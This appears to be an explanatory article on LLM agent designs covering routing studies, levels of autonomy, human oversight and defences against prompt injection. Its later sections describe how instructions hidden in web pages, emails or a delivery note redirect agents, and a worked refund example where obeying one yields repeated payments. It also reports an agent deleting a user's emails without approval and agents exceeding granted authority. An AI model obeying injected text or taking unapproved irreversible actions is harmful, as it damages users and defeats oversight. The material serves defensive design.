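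Zhou and colleagues ran each design once per task, so their data can't separate R from U. They set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, to zero. This reduces the variation between runs but doesn't remove it. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) ran 14 models twice on the same 294 questions at temperature zero, and 5.4% of the scores changed. In *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran web agents twice at temperature zero, and 12% to 14% of task outcomes changed. Web pages change between runs, and a provider's servers may not process the same request in the same way twice.

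### What repeating one design achieves

A fair test gives a single design as many attempts as the hindsight chooser had. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* compared four planning designs: its search and hierarchical designs, a fixed plan, and a plan that the agent revises after each step. Across three models and four benchmarks, hindsight choice beat the best single design by 3 to 24 points. When the best single design was given three tries on three of the benchmarks, with a task counted as solved if any try succeeded, the advantage of hindsight choice was between −2.5 and +2.7 points.

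The table shows their ALFWorld results without the search design, which makes several attempts of its own.

| ALFWorld, success (%) | Hierarchical design, one try | Any of three designs, one try each | Hierarchical design, any of three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84.0 | 89.8 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 71.4 | 84.3 | 89.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 60.0 | 78.1 | 81.3 |

Repeating the best design found more solutions than trying three different designs. The last two columns assume a perfect judge of which attempts succeeded.

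Wei and colleagues found a similar result when they varied what a web agent sees, such as the text of a page, a screenshot or both. Adding the best new way of showing the page raised the hindsight score by 2 to 7 points, while rerunning an existing one raised it by 5 to 8. Chen compared models instead of designs, drawing 30 answers to each of 500 maths problems from three models. The best single model solved 96.1% of the problems, and taking one answer from each model gave at least one correct answer for 98.0% of them. Taking three answers from the best model alone did practically as well.

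Studies differ on how much luck inflates the hindsight score. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) measured a gap of 0.113 on 240 geometry problems and estimated that sampling noise alone would produce 0.096. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) found that simple hindsight estimates overstated improvements in quality by only 1.2% on average but improvements in cost by 37.5%. Choosing by cost in hindsight favors runs that happened to be cheap, and costs vary more widely than scores.

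The published scores give a rough breakdown of the 19.3 points in *Select-then-Solve*. Choosing the best design for each benchmark, instead of each task, would have gained about 8 points on average over the best fixed design. This part is more believable, since luck can't easily explain a gap like the 44 points on GAIA, although scoring faults contribute to it. The other 11 points come from choosing different designs for tasks within the same benchmark. Much of that could be luck, and only repeated runs would show how much.

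### A router trained on past results

A real router has to choose before it sees any result. The one in *Select-then-Solve* is a simple classifier. Its inputs are 1,536 numbers from an embedding model, which represent the meaning of the task's text, and 22 features, including which benchmark the task comes from, how long it is and whether it contains code. Zhou and colleagues took 532 tasks, left out those that no design had solved, and labelled each of the rest with the design that had solved it using the fewest tokens. They then trained a separate classifier for each model to predict the label and tested the classifiers on the other 229 tasks.

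| Success on test tasks (%) | Direct | Best fixed design | Router | Model's own choice | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.3 | 62.4 | 64.2 | 67.1 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.5 | 55.5 | 61.0 | 56.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 49.8 | 50.7 | 54.6 | 42.4 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 24.9 | 32.8 | 32.8 | 27.5 | 56.8 |
| Average | 47.6 | 50.3 | 53.1 | 48.4 | 68.9 |

The router beat the best fixed design by 2.8 points on average, or 26 more correct answers in 916 attempts. Thirteen of the 26 came from Gemini, whose tool-using designs had the suspicious maths scores, so the router may have gained partly by learning to avoid a scoring fault. Zhou and colleagues report that the router recovers up to 37% of the hindsight gap, measured from direct answering. Measured from the best fixed design, it recovers 15% on average.

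The labels may also limit the router's performance. GPT-5 solved 62 HotpotQA questions by direct answering and 70 with ReAct. When direct answering succeeds, it is nearly always the cheapest design that does, so it is probably the most common label, and a router trained on these labels will tend to choose it even though it solves fewer questions. The study doesn't compare the router with a table that lists the most accurate design for each benchmark, which would be a useful comparison.

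The stronger argument for the router is its token use. With GPT-5, it used about 7,000 tokens per task, compared with 14,000 for ReAct and 3,500 for direct answering. For each additional correct answer over direct answering, the router used about 90,000 extra tokens, while ReAct, the best fixed design, used about 500,000.

Lee tested how well a simple lookup table can choose among models. The 294 questions covered seven types of task in English, Korean and Hindi. To reduce the effect of luck, Lee counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right in both runs. The best single model missed 29 questions that at least one other model answered correctly. Assigning one model to each type of task recovered 21 of these, and assigning one to each combination of type and language recovered two more. A cleverer router could have recovered at most the remaining six. The table that Lee adopted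 answered 262 questions correctly for $3.33, while the best single model answered 245 correctly for $7.69. Lee built and scored the table on the same questions, so it would probably do less well on new ones.

More elaborate routers don't seem to do much better. Lee cites a comparison of 21 routing methods in which the top five were within 0.22 points of each other on average, and the best was 10 to 30 points below the hindsight score. Part of that gap may be luck, which no router can predict.

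Routing is especially hard when agents often fail. A router can learn from a task only if at least one option solves it, and the best option in each of Wei and colleagues' tests solved between 2% and 36% of the tasks. Where more than one option succeeded, about half of the outcomes changed when the researchers repeated the runs, so many of the labels for training a router were unreliable. They built five kinds of router, and none reliably beat using one well-chosen option for every task. Sending the tasks that no option solves to the cheapest one would cut costs by 9.5% to 30.6% without lowering success, but a router would have to recognise those tasks in advance.

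### Models that choose for themselves

Zhou and colleagues also described the six designs to each model and asked it to pick one for each task. They write that all the models did worse this way than with the learned router, but they also report that GPT-5 scored 67.1% when choosing for itself and 64.2% with the router. Their detailed table instead gives 60.3% for GPT-5's own choices. This is exactly the score for direct answering, which GPT-5 chose every time according to one figure caption. The lower number may come from an earlier run, since in another table GPT-5 chose direct answering for only 65% of tasks. If 67.1% is right, GPT-5 solved seven more of the 229 test tasks by choosing for itself than with the router. This is too few to establish that its own choices were better, but it contradicts the claim that they were worse.

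The weaker models chose badly. Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-30B picked ReAct for 42% and 48% of tasks, including knowledge questions they could answer directly. Qwen3-Max scored seven points lower than when it always answered directly.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, models chose among the four planning designs. They did worse than the best fixed design in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 72.1% with its own choices and 91.8% when it always used search. The researchers then shuffled each model's choices at random among the tasks, keeping the same number of each design. The real choices did no better than the shuffled ones, so there is no reliable evidence that the models matched the design to the task. Letting the models reason before choosing didn't consistently help. Giving them eight examples of tasks matched to designs helped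 in most cases, by up to 16 points, but on ALFWorld they still scored lower than when they always used search.

Training can make a model better at choosing. *A²FM* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) describes a single model with 32 billion weights and three modes. It answers at once in instant mode, writes a chain of thought in reasoning mode, and uses search, web pages and code in agentic mode. It starts its reply with the name of a mode and then continues in that mode.

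The training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to copy about 11,000 examples, each with a mode and a solution in that mode. The second stage used reinforcement learning. The model attempted each question 12 times, three times in each mode and three times in a mode of its own choice. A correct answer in the right format normally earned a reward of 1. If the instant mode could usually answer the question, a correct answer in another mode earned only

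1 − p²

where p is the share of the nine forced attempts that succeeded. If eight of the nine succeeded, a correct answer in reasoning or agentic mode earned about 0.21. Hard questions carried no such penalty.

The trained model used instant mode for 61% of the easy questions in SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level knowledge questions, and for 5% of the difficult ones. When it chose the mode itself, it cost $0.0049 per correct answer, compared with $0.0073 when it always used agentic mode and $0.0089 when it always used reasoning mode. Its accuracy was slightly lower than when the researchers set the best mode for each benchmark, averaging 53.8% against 55.4% over all the benchmarks except the two AIME sets. On HLE, it scored 16.7% when it chose the mode and 20.6% when it always used tools.

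The cost figures include tokens but not tool fees. At OpenAI's price of one cent per search, one search would cost twice as much as one of the trained model's correct answers. Including search fees would probably increase the model's saving over always using tools and reduce its saving over always reasoning, because reasoning mode makes no searches.

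## How much autonomy does each design involve?

An agent's design also determines whether the developer or the model decides each step of a task. The developer can set the steps in advance by writing them into a program. Otherwise, the model decides them, either once at the start, at certain points along the way, or after every result.

Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, where code written in advance controls the order of model calls and tool use, from agents, where the model controls it. A workflow for customer messages might use one model call to sort each message into a category and a second, with a prompt written for that category, to reply. The model does the sorting and writing but can't add, skip or reorder steps.

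The table orders the designs from least to most autonomy.

| Design | Who chooses the next step | When the choice can change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | The developer, in code | Never during a task |
| Fixed plan | The model, once, sometimes with a person's approval | Never during a task |
| Plan with revisions | The model, at the start and at each revision | After a failed step, a finished stage or a set number of results |
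| ReAct | The model | After every observation |

The boundaries between designs aren't sharp. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a planner that reconsiders its whole plan after every step, which gives the model as much autonomy as ReAct does. An act-only agent has the same autonomy as a ReAct agent, because the model chooses the actions whether or not it writes out its thoughts. Direct answering and CoT are not in the table because they take no actions.

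### How involved is the user?

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, measure autonomy differently, by how far developers design an agent to work without its user. They define five levels by the user's role:

1. **Operator.** The user directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. **Collaborator.** The user and the agent both plan and carry out parts of the task, and the user can take over at any time.
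3. **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expertise.
4. **Approver.** The agent contacts the user only when something blocks it or when a consequential action needs permission.
5. **Observer.** The user can only watch and switch the agent off.

This scale can rank designs in a different order from the table. A workflow that starts whenever an email arrives and finishes with nobody watching is at level 5, although the model chooses none of the steps. A ReAct agent, whose model proposes every step, is at a much lower level if it needs permission for every call. To describe an agent properly, a developer has to state both how much the model decides and how much of that a person checks.

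Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses their scale to decide how strictly a company should control an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 30 products, based on public documents rather than tests. Chat assistants mostly worked at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business platforms were at levels 1 or 2 while people set up an agent, but the finished agent often ran at levels 3 to 5.

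### How long do deployed agents run alone?

In 2025, most companies gave their agents little autonomy. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in use or on trial. Sixteen of the 20 teams used a workflow with steps defined in advance. One system for insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews the medical need and then identifies risks. The model decides only how to carry out each step. In the survey, 68% of the systems ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% for fewer than five. The teams said they limited autonomy to keep their systems reliable. The researchers recruited many respondents through their own professional networks, so the percentages are rough.

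Coding agents run for longer, but usually not much longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis by the software vendor jellyfishresearch, reports that the longest-running 0.1% of agents later ran for more than an hour, and that over 80% of long stretches had little supervision.

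People also supervise differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data, new users let Claude Code run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action in advance to stepping in when something went wrong.

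*At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarises a study of Anthropic's own staff. By August 2026, the agents that employees started and steered worked six hours for every hour the employees worked, but about 80% of an interactive session was spent waiting for a person to answer. At that rate, ten minutes of agent work takes 50 minutes to finish.

Companies remain cautious about removing people altogether. Among surveyed firms that use autonomous agents, 56% in August allowed some changes to live systems without human review or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July (Plumb, 2026, *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*). A drop that large in one month may partly reflect who answered each survey.

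### What more autonomy buys and costs

Autonomy helps when a task needs a step that nobody foresaw, or when a step fails and the agent has to find another way. Anthropic's records of its own staff are consistent with this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the number of times people stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models could explain both changes, so stepping in less often may not have caused the improvement.

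One drawback is that nobody knows in advance how long a loop will run or how much it will cost. In the GAIA experiment, ReAct made more than three times as many tool calls as plan-then-execute. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some AI researchers' coding agents cost as much as $23,000 a day. A cap on steps or spending limits the bill, but it also stops some runs that would have succeeded.

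Another risk is that an agent may do something irreversible. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email in February 2026 and told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. The agent apparently lost this instruction when it condensed her large inbox to fit its context window, and it began deleting messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The same article cites tests by Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of runs.

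Yue's instruction existed only as text in the context, so nothing enforced it once the text was gone. If the scaffold had refused to run the delete command without a confirmation, losing the instruction wouldn't have mattered.

### How a fixed plan limits hidden instructions

The third drawback is vulnerability to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email or a web page. *SPA* (2026) attributes the problem to models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, as ordinary language. A ReAct agent is especially vulnerable because it chooses each action after reading the previous result. If a web page contains an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger, the agent may treat it as part of its task.

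A plan that the model writes before it reads any outside text limits what such an order can do. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, and Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, both make the argument, which runs as follows:

1. The planner receives the user's request and the list of tools, with no text from outside.
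2. It writes the full list of tool calls, and the scaffold stores the list.
3. The scaffold runs the first call, and the result may contain an attacker's instructions.
4. The scaffold takes the second call from the stored list. No model chooses it at this point, so the attacker's text can't replace it or add another.

The difference is visible in the notation used earlier for ReAct. A ReAct agent chooses each action from the current context:

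aₜ = π(cₜ)

Here π stands for the model's way of choosing, and cₜ contains every tool result so far. A strict planner chooses all its actions from the first context, which contains only the request:

(a₁, …, aₙ) = π(c₁)

Tool results don't appear on the right-hand side, so they can't affect which actions the agent takes, though they can still affect the inputs to those actions.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Its plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss at a fixed address. An attacker who sends the user a calendar invitation can't make the assistant delete messages or write to someone else, but can still change what the email says.

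### Where the protection stops

The plan protects the sequence of actions, but an attacker can do serious harm without changing it. *SPA* gives the example of a bank transfer that follows the user's intended steps but goes to an account the attacker chose. General-purpose tools increase this risk. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a plan containing only a file search and a file move could still copy private files to a public drive if hidden text supplies the file names.

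The planner's inputs may also be unsafe. A user may paste in a message that contains an attack, and the supplier of a malicious tool can write a description that steers the planner towards using it. The protection also weakens if a step of the plan is a small ReAct loop, because the model inside it chooses actions after reading results. Del Rosario and colleagues therefore recommend giving each step only the tools it needs, so that an agent adding up a bill can't send an email.

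Revising the plan removes much of the protection, because hidden text in the results the model has read can influence the new steps it writes. Revisions help an agent recover from problems such as a crushed box or a closed oven, but they also let an attacker influence the plan unless the scaffold restricts what a revision may add.

A stricter design uses one model to plan and call tools without reading outside text, and a second model, which has no tools, to read that text. The scaffold stores the second model's output under a name, such as `$VAR`, that the first model can pass along without seeing the contents. The contents may still be false. This design also rules out some tasks. Guerin and Guerin report that CaMeL, a system that separates control from data, solved 77% of the tasks in a security benchmark called AgentDojo with provable guarantees.

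Training models to resist injected instructions and screening their actions can also work well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test by Trajectory Labs with 72 attack scenarios, each run ten times. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models when an automatic check reviewed their actions, and 0.09% succeeded on average without it. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with a similar check and 19.03% without. Anthropic commissioned the test, and the attackers had developed their attacks on an older Claude model. A fixed set of attacks also can't show how often an attacker who adapts would succeed. Guerin and Guerin cite a study in which adaptive attackers broke 12 such defences, with a success rate above 90% against each. A fixed plan gives a narrower guarantee, but one that doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

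### Where a person can step in

A person can approve the plan once, approve individual calls, or watch the agent and interrupt it.

Approving the plan takes the least time, and people seem to consider plans carefully. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them but only 3% of the requests to run a single command. This may be partly because plans involve preferences, while most commands are routine.

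Approving a plan doesn't guarantee independent judgement. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. Where more than one choice was reasonable, 86% of their choices matched the option that the researchers had randomly assigned the agent to favour. Because the assignment was random, the analysts can't have agreed so often just because the agent's option was better.

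Approving a plan also does little if the agent doesn't follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, agents that received their plan only as text in the prompt carried out its steps in order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. They followed long plans least often. On the Mind2Web website tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed 39% of plans with four or five steps and 6% of those with more than ten. Approval is therefore much more useful when the scaffold enforces the plan.

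If the agent may revise its plan, someone has to read the new version. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) models the cost of reviewing a revision that changes D actions as

σ₀ + σ₁D

where σ₀ is the fixed cost of looking at the plan again and σ₁ is the cost of checking each change. Suppose that reopening a plan takes a person 30 seconds, each changed step takes ten seconds, and an hour of the person's time costs $60. A revision that changes three steps then costs $1 to review, more than 250 times what the model charged to write the revision in the earlier example. The paper argues that as planning gets cheaper, an agent that looks only at the quality of its plan will revise it at nearly every disturbance, unless the design puts a price on changes.

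**Approving individual calls** should catch more, since the person sees each action just before it happens, but in practice people stop reading the requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so developers protecting their own code may be more careful, and Anthropic was making the case for its own classifier. Still, the decline over a session is a good reason to ask less often.

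Asking for approval only before actions that are hard to undo would sharply reduce the number of requests. In Anthropic's February data, about 0.8% of tool calls looked irreversible, which would mean one request per 125 calls. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise puts human approval before actions whose effects could spread widely, and removes tools that a task doesn't need. However, a person or a system must first recognise the risky calls. Anthropic used a model to label its data, and even a model that mislabels only one call in a thousand could miss a harmful one.

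**Watching the agent** leaves it free to work, but oversight then depends on what the person can see and how quickly they can stop it. Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 products showed the agent's actions and reasoning in detail, and 20 documented a way to pause or stop it. Four products that could run unattended documented no way to do either. In Guerin and Guerin's design, a person can send a message while the agent works. Steps already running still finish, but the scaffold starts no new ones until a model call has dealt with the message.

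People can seldom read everything their agents write. Fortin reports that reading all of it would take even Anthropic's non-technical staff more than half their working week. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that visible reasoning has become a less reliable record in recent models.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long-term use of automated systems weakens the skills overseers need. If they are right, a person added to oversee an autonomous design provides less protection over time.

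### A refund agent under three designs

A shop's refund agent has two tools, one that looks up orders and one that issues payments. A customer writes that the $60 blender from order 4471 arrived broken. The shop has already replaced that blender under order 4502, and the replacement is the one that is broken. Someone has also hidden an instruction in the delivery note on order 4471, telling the agent to send further payments to another account.

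In a fixed workflow, one model call extracts the order number and the reason from the customer's message. Ordinary code then looks up order 4471 and checks that the shop hasn't already refunded or replaced it. If the check passes, the code refunds the recorded price to the original card. Here it fails, so the code passes the case to an employee, and the customer has to wait. The model never reads the delivery note, so the hidden instruction has no effect.

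With a fixed plan, the model writes both calls before either runs:

`#E1 = LookUpOrder[4471]`
`#E2 = IssuePayment[price from #E1, card from #E1]`

An employee could approve this plan, but at that point neither the employee nor the model has information about the replacement, so the scaffold would refund the wrong order. A condition that the order must still be open would prevent this and send the case to an employee, as before. The hidden instruction can't add a second payment, and it can't change the price or card number if the scaffold copies them directly from the database. But if a model reads the whole record and fills them in, the note could supply a different account.

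A ReAct agent looks up order 4471, sees that the shop replaced it, looks up order 4502 and refunds that one. ReAct is the only one of the three designs that can solve the problem without an employee. The delivery note also stays in the agent's context for every later choice. With a limit of 20 tool calls and $60 per payment, an agent that obeyed the note after its first lookup could make 19 payments, worth $1,140.

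The payment tool can prevent most of this. If its code allows only one refund per order, only for this customer's orders, and only to the original card, the agent can still follow the trail to order 4502 but can't send money to a stranger. At worst, it could still refund orders the customer placed but isn't entitled to have refunded. Requiring an employee to approve a second refund to the same customer would reduce that risk too, and the employee would see the actual amount and order before deciding.

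Published advice on customer service differs in the same way. Anthropic's guide describes it as a natural fit for agents, because conversations are unpredictable and programs can issue refunds. For a furniture shop's chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest matching each message to a list of permitted requests, although this would turn away some reasonable requests. The two approaches suit different tools, since an open loop is much safer when the payment tool enforces its own limits.

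### Autonomy is not success

A design can have a lot of autonomy and little success, or the reverse. A short program can win the Game of 24 without a model deciding anything. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, so they worked just as independently on the 54% they didn't complete. The agents in the planning test with hidden rules also ran unaided but rarely recognised impossible tasks.

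Ordinary benchmarks mix the two because they test agents with nobody available to help. An agent that would finish a task after one approval scores the same as one that would never finish it. Feng and colleagues propose testing each agent first without help, then with someone who only approves or rejects, and then with someone who also gives advice, until its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose an agent solves 60% of tasks alone and 85% when a person answers its requests for approval. It is a level 4 agent if the threshold is 80% and a level 5 agent if the threshold is 50%. It could therefore work unattended on tasks where a 40% failure rate is acceptable, such as drafting search queries, but need an approver to issue refunds.
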